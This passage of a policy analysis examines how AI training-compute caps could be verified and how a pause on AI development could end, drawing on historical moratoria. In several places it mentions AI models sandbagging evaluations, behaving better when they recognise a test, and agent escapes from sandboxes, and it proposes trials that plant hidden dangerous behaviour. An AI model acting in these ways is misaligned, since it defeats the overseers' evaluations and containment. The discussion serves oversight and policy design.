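| 10^25 | EU threshold | 800 | 1.2 megawatts |
| 10^26 | American state thresholds | 8,000 | 12 megawatts |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's cap | 80,000 | 120 megawatts |

A cluster of 80,000 chips would be very hard to hide because it draws about as much power as 100,000 American homes. But 80 chips fit in ten servers, and their power use could go unnoticed in the electricity bill of a large office building. The 16-chip rule is meant to address this problem, since a cluster of that size would need almost five years to reach 10^24 operations, but it requires inspectors to look for very small clusters.

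### What each check can reveal

Governments could start with checks that rely on records and people, without adding anything to chips. Some of these checks show only that computers exist and others show that they are running, but very few show what the computers are running.

| Check | Do the computers exist? | Are they running? | What are they running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Yes, at the first buyer | No | No |
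| Data-centre registration | Yes, if the owner registers | No | Only what the owner declares |
| Electricity use | Roughly | Yes | No |
| Satellite images | At large sites | Often | No |
| Cloud customer checks | Yes, at that provider | Yes, for each customer | Partly |
| Financial audit | Yes, from invoices | Roughly | Seldom |
| Inspectors | Yes, where they have access | Yes | Yes, if the logs are honest |
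| Whistleblowers | If they know the site | If they know the site | Yes, if they know the project |

Sales records are a good start because few companies make advanced chips, but they don't show where chips go after someone resells or smuggles them. What registration covers depends on the minimum size the law sets. President Biden's revoked order set it at a capacity of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A company with five separate centres of 20,000 chips each would have stayed below that figure at every site. Together, the five could still reach 10^26 operations in the same 29 days if the links between them didn't slow training, though in practice they would slow it somewhat. A registration law should therefore apply to the total capacity a company controls, including what it rents.

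Electricity records and satellite images can reveal large unregistered sites and show whether they are running, as the images of Horinger did. But chips use power and give off heat whether they are training a model or serving customers, so neither check can establish that a particular run broke the cap.

Cloud providers and auditors can help check compliance with a cap on training compute. A provider bills by the chip and the hour, so it can calculate the most computing a customer could have done without reading the customer's code. It also needs to know whether several customers are really one company. An auditor can estimate computing from a company's spending. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. That would stand out in most companies' accounts, though less so at a developer that spends tens of billions of dollars. A run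 of 10^24 operations would cost about $1.4 million and might not stand out in any company's accounts.

The hardest case for all these outside checks is an illegal training run inside a legal data centre. Over a year, 100,000 chips running at 40 percent of peak perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Officials could compare that total with what the company reports, but a 10 percent error in their estimate would be larger than an entire run of 10^26 operations. The biggest developers, the cap's main targets, could therefore hide a forbidden run within the margin of error.

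Inspectors can narrow that margin on site, because the software that assigns chips to jobs normally records how many chips each job used and for how long. These records give an upper limit on the number of operations each job performed. Inspectors then have to separate training from ordinary use. Comparing digital fingerprints of a model's files before and after a job would help, because training changes the model's weights and answering customers does not. A dishonest company could falsify the records, but it would also have to make them agree with its power bills, its invoices and what its engineers remember.

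A company's own engineers may be the best check on illegal training runs. If 100 people know about a run and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. In practice, employees influence one another and a company would try to keep the group small, but frontier training is hard to do with only a few people.

### What special hardware would add

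Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a way to check what a chip has been doing without trusting its owner's logs. It has three parts:

1. Software built into the chip occasionally saves a copy of the piece of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check that retraining from this record would produce the saved copies.
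3. Chip-producing countries track every chip, so that nobody can build up a supply that inspectors don't know about.

As with smuggled chips, inspectors only need to check a random sample. If a company used 8,000 of its 100,000 chips in a secret run, a sample of 36 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The developer can submit fingerprints of its records, and the detailed checks can be done securely, so inspectors don't need to see its trade secrets.

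Shavit presents the scheme as a set of open problems to be solved before it can be installed. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find or upgrade them. The method also cannot detect small training runs or stop someone who has trained a forbidden model from copying it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to examine how several verification methods could support one another. It divides inspectors' work into two tasks, confirming that what a developer declares is true and making sure that nothing is left undeclared in known or hidden data centres. It proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle accomplish both tasks on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices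 that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying.

The devices and sensors could be fitted around chips already in use, which would avoid much of the problem Shavit raises with old hardware. But Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The personnel-based layers need much less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Satellite images are a weaker supplement.

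The plan covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. That suits a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, but not a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which someone could break with 80 chips in a year.

### Companies are easier to check than rival states

Within one country, the government can use its legal powers to make up for much of the missing technology. It can subpoena the power company and the cloud provider, question engineers under oath and reward people who report violations. It can also criminalize running a large cluster without keeping logs, so prosecutors would not always have to prove that a training run exceeded the cap. If the penalties are large enough, a company that makes most of its money lawfully would have little reason to risk a violation.

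AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that the American government could restrict frontier development with almost no further preparation. Its main proposal would limit the share of a company's computing used for research, rather than the size of each training run. At least 70 percent would have to serve outside customers, and 25 percent would go to safety research whose code and results the company publishes. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the shares, although staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if penalties were harsh.

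A rival state can obstruct almost every way of enforcing a cap without special hardware. It controls the courts, the utilities and the police, and it can threaten anyone who talks. If it chose 20 loyal engineers, each with a 0.5 percent chance of informing a foreign government, the chance of a leak would fall from 87 percent to about 10 percent. It may also refuse inspections out of a legitimate concern that inspectors could be spies.

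Arms control gives some reason to think a compute cap could be enforced. Shavit notes that Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random under the START treaties because it got the same assurance in return. However, computation is harder to verify because inspectors can't count it like missiles and have only records to check once it is finished. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors may do. This works if the other parties are prepared to respond to a refusal, since there is no court to do so for them.

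A domestic cap at 10^26 or above therefore looks enforceable with existing tools, at least against companies with known data centres and many employees. Between the United States and China, the same tools would probably reveal a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips, but they would give much less assurance about what either country was doing inside its declared data centres. Scher and colleagues propose stationing inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips until better hardware arrives, but neither government seems likely to agree to that soon.

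A domestic cap would also do less than an international one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project expects it to take longer, because the American models available to copy or steal would be less advanced.

### What counts as training?

A company can obey a cap on each training run and still use far more compute than the cap to develop a model. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations, and a developer makes ten attempts of 3 × 10^25 each and keeps the best one. The released model is well under the limit, but the developer used three times the limit to produce it and learned something from each failed attempt. Counting failed runs toward the cap will penalise companies for crashes and honest mistakes, but exempting them will lead some companies to fail runs deliberately.

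Synthetic data raises a similar question. One model can write text or solve problems for another to learn from, and producing this material may take more computing than training the second model on it. Aguirre's wording, which covers everything that goes into a model's output, seems broad enough to include the computing used to produce the data. But the data may come from another company. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data, and auditors would have to check both promises.

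Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary use of the model until the developer feeds the results back into it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the early, most general stage of training), but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A cap that covered only pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

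However well training is defined, a cap on training compute doesn't cover the computing a model uses when it answers. An operator can often get better results from a reasoning model by letting it work longer or by running many copies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Aguirre's limit on computing speed addresses this gap, though at 10^20 operations a second it would let one system use 100,000 H100s at full speed. Someone would also have to decide whether a thousand agents that exchange messages count as one system.

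Limiting all of a company's research computing avoids most of these disputes. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) recommends a hard cap because measures such as six-month pauses on training runs would have significant downsides on their own. Under the AI Futures Project's figures, a company with 100,000 H100s would have 5 percent of its computing left for capabilities research, or about 6 × 10^25 operations a year for failed runs, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and everything else. Auditors would still have to check that computing reported as serving customers was not being used for research.

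### The same ability for less computing

A fixed cap becomes looser every year, because researchers find ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that would take 9 × 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 in two years, and a cap of 10^26 will no longer block it. To keep the permitted ability constant, the government would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^25 over those two years.

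A threefold fall each year is a reasonable figure, but the estimates vary a lot. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a set level of performance had halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. Over two years, a fixed cap would become about 3 times looser at the slow end of that range and 28 times looser at the fast end.

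Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is a problem for the draft treaty, which restricts research on algorithms so that progress below its cap slows down. A ban on new model designs would not restrict the larger source of improvement unless it also covered ways of selecting and cleaning data.

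The experiments by Patel and Han went up to only 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and some improvements work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves 10 percent of the compute in a small run and 75 percent in a large one. If many improvements are like that, a low cap would lose effectiveness more slowly than a high one, because developers under the low cap could not test or use methods that need larger scale.

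### A sudden change in the trend

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), covers 13 models, all measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

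A cap on training compute would have prevented this jump if OpenAI achieved it mainly by using more compute. If OpenAI mainly found better methods, the jump could have happened under the cap, and a government that had planned to lower its limit at the old pace would already be far behind. The loss figures alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), suggests a mundane explanation that combines them in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, two years of research and a large stock of unused computing took effect at about the same time. The rate would then slow once the company had caught up. This is plausible and fits the earlier part of the graph. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar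 scores despite being almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. He also mentions a concern that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

The episode is a reason for caution about forecasts of either faster or slower progress. Early in 2025, Caputo could cite good evidence that progress in pretraining was slowing, but within about a year it was faster than before. A regulator could learn more than outsiders can by requiring developers to report compute and loss together for every model, since a fall in loss without a rise in compute would reveal better methods.

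### Does lowering the cap bring measurement back?

A legislature could avoid measurement by writing a schedule into the law, for example by dividing the cap by three every year. Companies could plan around the schedule, and officials would have no measurement to dispute. But after two years, the cap would be about three times too loose if efficiency improved at the fast end of the range that Ho and colleagues found, and almost three times too strict if it improved at the slow end.

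Alternatively, the cap could be adjustable. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an international agency the power to lower it to compensate for better algorithms. To do so sensibly, the agency needs to measure how much compute a given ability now takes. It doesn't have to measure danger, which is much harder. Each year, it could test models on a fixed, secret set of tasks and find out how much compute was used to train the most efficient model that passed. But developers would have a reason to hide their best methods, since every reported improvement would lower the cap. A general test could also miss a dangerous skill that was improving faster than the rest.

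In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposes limiting loss directly. He argues for making loss a common measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards, and he suggests limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Such a limit would not need lowering whenever someone found a more efficient way to pretrain, because the improvement would show up in the loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published his company's figures. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss does not account for reinforcement learning.

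Loss is also easier to manipulate than a count of operations. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and try to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as part of a larger scheme, but they warn that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held and could use them all at once if it were relaxed.

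The AI Futures Project would keep its compute limits and adjust them to measured capabilities, using a combined index and some private tests. Developers might train their models to do badly on those tests. The project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the same tasks, but this method also depends on how good the evaluations are.

Lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce. A limit of 10^26 that falls threefold a year reaches about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years, and the number of H100s needed to break it in a year drops from 8,000 to about 100. Newer chips would reduce that number further. Aguirre expects his own system to have to cover ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips. Sales records, power bills and satellite images work well for monitoring a factory-sized site but would be of little use for a few servers in a back room.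 A government that starts with these checks therefore has a few years to develop hardware that could replace them or to find another basis for its limit.

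## What would have to be true for a pause on AI development to end?

A pause stops some kind of AI development altogether, but only for a time, whereas a cap on training compute lets smaller projects continue and can stay in force for years. Whoever imposes a pause therefore has to decide when developers may start again. This is harder than starting the pause, which is fairly simple apart from verifying that training has stopped.

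A pause can end on a set date, after a specified event, on a finding that development is safe, or by the decision of a named body. A date requires no assessment, but the pause may expire with nothing learned. An event, such as the opening of a new agency, is usually easy to recognise but may never happen, which would make a temporary pause permanent. A finding that development is now safe requires the measurement that nobody could make when the pause began. A named body can decide with or without evidence, so the pause may end because a new president takes office or because companies lobby well. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models ended after eighteen days through a decision by a named body.

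The choice also determines who must win a vote. Supporters must win one to extend a pause that expires on a set date, while opponents must win one to end a pause that has no date. Congress has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). When a legislature is likely to do nothing, what happens by default may matter more than the wording of the condition for ending the pause.

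### Six months, or until everyone agrees

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

The words "at least" allowed for a much longer pause. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The pause could have ended in September 2023 if only the minimum period had to pass, but it might still be running if the protocols had to be finished, since Bommasani and colleagues found in 2025 that a rigorous science of AI evaluation did not exist. No leading developer paused, so nobody had to choose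 between the two readings. A rival also could not easily tell whether its next model would be more powerful than GPT-4, and therefore covered by the pause, because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret and the letter gave no figure.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets no end date. The prohibition would last until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the development will be done safely and controllably.

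If a survey found that 70 percent of AI researchers think superintelligence can be built safely, people would disagree about whether that was a consensus. The other 30 percent might include people who expect a disaster, and many of the majority work for companies that want to build it. The researchers would also be using theory and weaker models to predict the behaviour of a system that does not exist yet. Public support is easier to measure, to within a few percentage points, but the result depends on how pollsters word the question and which country's public they ask. The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition has been met. That omission is acceptable in a one-sentence statement, but a law with the same wording would probably become a permanent ban.

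### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes efforts to pass such a ban in Britain. The American bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent prohibition, and the two would end very differently.

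The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

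So the pause ends with an event, and nobody has to show that AI has become safer. The sponsors have described the event in several ways. A 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions only a federal regulator that has established safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, also requires the regulator to be "up and running" and to have processes for reviewing models.

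These differences could matter in court. A department with 1,000 posts that loses 100 people a year and takes three months to replace each one has about 25 vacancies at any time, so on a literal reading it is never fully staffed. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by filling them quickly and issuing clear but weak rules.

In March, Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), had set an even looser condition for ending a pause. It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. Congress can always repeal its own moratorium, so the condition mainly keeps construction frozen if Congress fails to agree on anything.

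The permanent part of the September bill depends much more on testing. Sanders and Casar define artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The bill goes further and bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison in some cases, reach reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The traits include these:

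| Precursor trait | What a tester would have to find out | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | How much faster research goes with the system than without it | How much faster is "greatly" |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | How much further a designer gets with the system's help | How much help is too much |
| Deceiving humans | Whether the system can mislead people | Whether lying on instruction, as in a game, counts |
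| Modifying its own functions | Whether the system can change how it works | Whether rewriting its own notes or tools counts |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | Whether it can break into a test network | How well defended the network must be |

The sponsors said in September that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw models that frontier laboratories already have. This seems right, given the wording it quotes. Reason cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's role in research. People could argue over whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such threshold.

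The end of the pause might therefore change less than it appears to. Even with the department staffed, its rules published and a company's charter granted, the company still could not release a model that can deceive people. Only a new Act of Congress could lift that ban. To show that a model lacked this ability, the developer would have to prove a negative.

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He said on a podcast that it should apply until there is better control of the situation. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until there are much better ideas about regulation and alignment, but he opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts. Neither man has said who would decide that his condition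 for ending a pause had been met.

### How earlier moratoria ended

Governments and scientists have paused risky work before, and four of those pauses ended in ways that historians can trace.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried about bacteria carrying genes for toxins or DNA from tumour viruses. The delay was to last until researchers understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

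The second alternative was met first. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could go ahead if containment matched its estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in June 1976. Besides laboratory precautions, the guidelines required weakened bacteria. For one class of experiments, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be able to survive outside the laboratory, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred a strain to meet that target. Nobody yet knew how likely an escaped organism was to hurt anyone. The NIH relaxed the rules after later experiments gave reassuring results.

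In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more infectious or more deadly. The pause covered work with influenza, SARS and MERS and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. The NIH commissioned a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages. It could compare the risks of some experiments, but its estimates of absolute risk were shaky because it had poor data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing each risky proposal. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension until the government wrote another policy.

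The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. Experts from both sides had concluded that a network of about 180 monitoring posts could detect most explosions down to five kilotons. Then American scientists analysed new data from underground tests and found that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought, which made agreement more difficult. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the United States followed two weeks later. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but left underground testing legal.

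The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Several governments blocked approvals, though no law required them to. In 1999, five of them said they would continue until the EU had rules for labelling such products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU passed those rules in 2003, the same year the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a trade complaint. Ministers still could not agree, so the European Commission used its own authority to approve imports of a sweetcorn that its scientific advisers had judged safe two years earlier. The EU approved very little for planting after that.

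| Moratorium | What people were waiting for | What ended it | Part played by new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Better hazard estimates or containment | Containment rules | It showed how well the bacteria survived, but not how dangerous they were |
| Gain-of-function funding | A new policy | Review of each proposal | It informed the policy but left large gaps |
| Nuclear tests | A treaty with inspections | A Soviet decision to resume | It made a full ban harder to agree |
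| Genetically modified crops | Labelling and tracing rules | New rules, then a Commission decision under trade pressure | Little, since the safety opinion already existed |

New procedures ended the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, politics ended the test moratorium, and both were needed to end the European halt. None of the four ended because someone had measured the danger. But this sample is biased because it includes only pauses that ended. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling and to reconsider by 1990, after assessing the stocks. Its scientists worked out a method for setting safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994. The moratorium is still in force even though the method exists, because the members never agreed on how to inspect the whalers and many no longer wanted whaling at all.

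### Does a pause need an evaluation to end?

Sceptics argue that ending a pause requires an evaluation, even though starting one does not. Supporters justify a pause by saying that nobody can show further development to be safe, so ending it before somebody can would mean abandoning the reason for it.

Taken literally, the argument is wrong, because a pause can end for many reasons. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on nuclear testing in 1961 by resuming its tests. The argument is more persuasive as a claim about ending a pause for a good reason, and creating a new review procedure only partly avoids the problem. When the health department began reviewing experiments with dangerous viruses, its reviewers still had to judge whether each experiment's benefits justified its risks. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would face the same question with its first charter application. The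 pause would have ended, but the department would still lack the evaluation it needed to answer that question.

The pause on recombinant DNA research offers a better model for ending a pause on AI, because researchers could test the containment without knowing how dangerous the contents were. Engineers can similarly test an isolated AI environment by attacking its barriers and counting how often an agent gets out. A rule that let developers resume training inside environments that passed such a test would require much less knowledge of the models themselves. It would suit research better than products, though, because customers want models that can send email and change files. The escapes at OpenAI in 2026 also suggest that the barriers need a lot of work.

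A pause can also be designed so that an evaluation triggers it rather than ends it. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) describes an August letter in which Sanders reminded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their companies had said they would stop or pause if their systems became too risky to control safely. A company that cannot measure that risk may never discover that it has reached the point where it promised to act.

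Supporters of a pause reply that it gives researchers time to build the missing tools. This is plausible, but it depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that researchers produce a good enough evaluation. The chance of getting one is then about 11 percent during a six-month pause and about 67 percent during a five-year pause. If extra money and staff doubled the yearly chance to 40 percent, the six-month figure would rise to only 23 percent. A short pause therefore seems unlikely to produce one unless the work is nearly finished or somebody has a specific target. Curtiss had a number to meet, but the researchers who were supposed to make AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt in 2023 had no target that definite.

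Another reply puts the burden of proof on developers, so that they lose when the evidence is poor. Somebody must still decide what counts as proof. If a developer has to show with 95 percent confidence that its agent causes serious damage in fewer than one in a million tasks, it needs about three million independent trials without a failure. Software can be tested that many times, but the result is valid only if the trials resemble real use and the agent doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. No number of trials can show directly that a new model will not cause a catastrophe that could happen only once, so a law that demanded such proof would amount to a permanent ban.

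Some people would accept a permanent ban, which needs no exit conditions but does need a lasting boundary between banned and permitted systems. The September bill doesn't require anyone to decide when superintelligence would be safe enough, but applying it still depends on judging whether a system matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. A low compute limit would be much easier to apply, though it would have to keep falling as methods improved. A permanent ban would also spare regulators from judging ever more capable systems, which is an advantage if they are likely to judge them badly.

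### What builds up while development stops

Critics worry about overhang, the chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause and take effect all at once when it ends. Suppose that each year the computing available for the largest training run grows fourfold and better methods make each operation three times as useful. If both trends continue through a two-year pause on training, the first run afterwards could use 16 times as much computing, nine times as efficiently, for a 144-fold increase in effective computing.

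Without the pause, developers would have reached the same level at about the same date, so the pause would not have made the final model more dangerous in itself. But developers would have missed the intermediate models and the small accidents and repairs that came with them. OpenAI's sudden progress in pretraining in 2026 may have come from an accidental overhang of this kind. The nuclear case is worse because the Soviet Union prepared during the moratorium, then carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever.

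The overhang argument is strong against a pause that covers only training and ends all at once. Governments can weaken it by also limiting chip production, or by lifting the pause in steps. In the example, a first training run using a ninth of the old computing limit would produce a model about as capable as the last one trained before the pause. To choose that fraction, officials would have to measure how much methods had improved. They would also have to resist pressure from companies that wanted to use their idle chips.

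Rivals who don't pause are a more serious problem. Roll Call reports that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump said that week that whoever wins the AI race "wins". If Scher and colleagues are right about how soon a Chinese company would catch up, a two-year American pause would delay the world's most capable model by only about six months. The United States would then have to either resume with nothing settled or fall behind.

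The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American pause would not depend on them. That gives the government something to offer in negotiations, though it also lets a rival gain by stalling. Eisenhower was more cautious in 1958. He offered to suspend nuclear tests for one year at a time if the Soviet Union stopped too, which led to almost three years without Soviet or American tests.

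The last objection is that safety research needs frontier models. Some failures appear only in capable systems, so researchers limited to today's models could be preparing for the wrong problems. This is a good reason not to expect a long pause to solve everything, but it is a weaker objection to a short pause, because safety researchers are still far from understanding the models they already have. The wording of the pause would determine whether they could keep studying those models. For example, a ban on possessing any system that can deceive people would stop scientists from studying deception in the systems most likely to deceive, unless it made an exception for research.

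### Drafting the exit

Here is how a legislature might word the conditions for ending a two-year pause on training runs above 10^25 operations. The terms in italics are undefined.

> 1. The pause ends on 1 January 2029 unless Congress extends it.
> 2. The Commission may end it earlier if, after consulting *independent experts*, it finds that *reliable evaluations* show that *adequate safeguards* keep the risk of *catastrophic harm* below an *acceptable level*.
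> 3. When the pause ends, the limit on each training run triples every six months, unless a *serious incident* occurs.
> 4. The President may suspend the pause if a foreign developer trains a *comparable model*.

| Undefined term | What the drafters left open | Could a simple fact replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | Whether people with past ties to developers may serve | Yes, such as no income from a developer for three years |
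| Reliable evaluations | How often a test may miss a dangerous model | Not at present |
| Adequate safeguards | Which attacks they must stop, and how often | Partly, through failure rates on a fixed list of attacks |
| Catastrophic harm | How many deaths or how much damage | Yes, as in California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Acceptable level | What chance of catastrophe is tolerable | Congress can pick a number, but nobody can tell whether a model meets it |
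| Serious incident | What must go wrong to stop the increases | Yes, such as a model entering an outside computer without permission |
| Comparable model | Whether to compare computing or ability | Partly, if officials can estimate the foreign run's computing |

The worst gaps are all in paragraph 2. Congress could delete it and still have a workable law. The pause would end on a known date, the limit would be close to 10^26 a year later, and a break-in would stop the increases. But the pause could then expire without Congress having learned anything to help it decide on an extension.

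To prevent that, Congress could order a trial of the evaluations and require the results six months before the date. Researchers would train a set of models, give some of them a hidden dangerous behaviour, and ask independent testers to find out which ones. If the testers caught all of 59 such models, Congress could be about 95 percent confident that they would catch at least 95 percent of similar ones. The other models would show how often the testers raised false alarms. The trial would not require anyone to know how dangerous any commercial model was. Behaviour that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by accident in training, so the results might overstate how well the testers would detect the latter. Even so, a poor score would give Congress a definite reason to extend the pause, and a good score would make it harder to justify keeping it.
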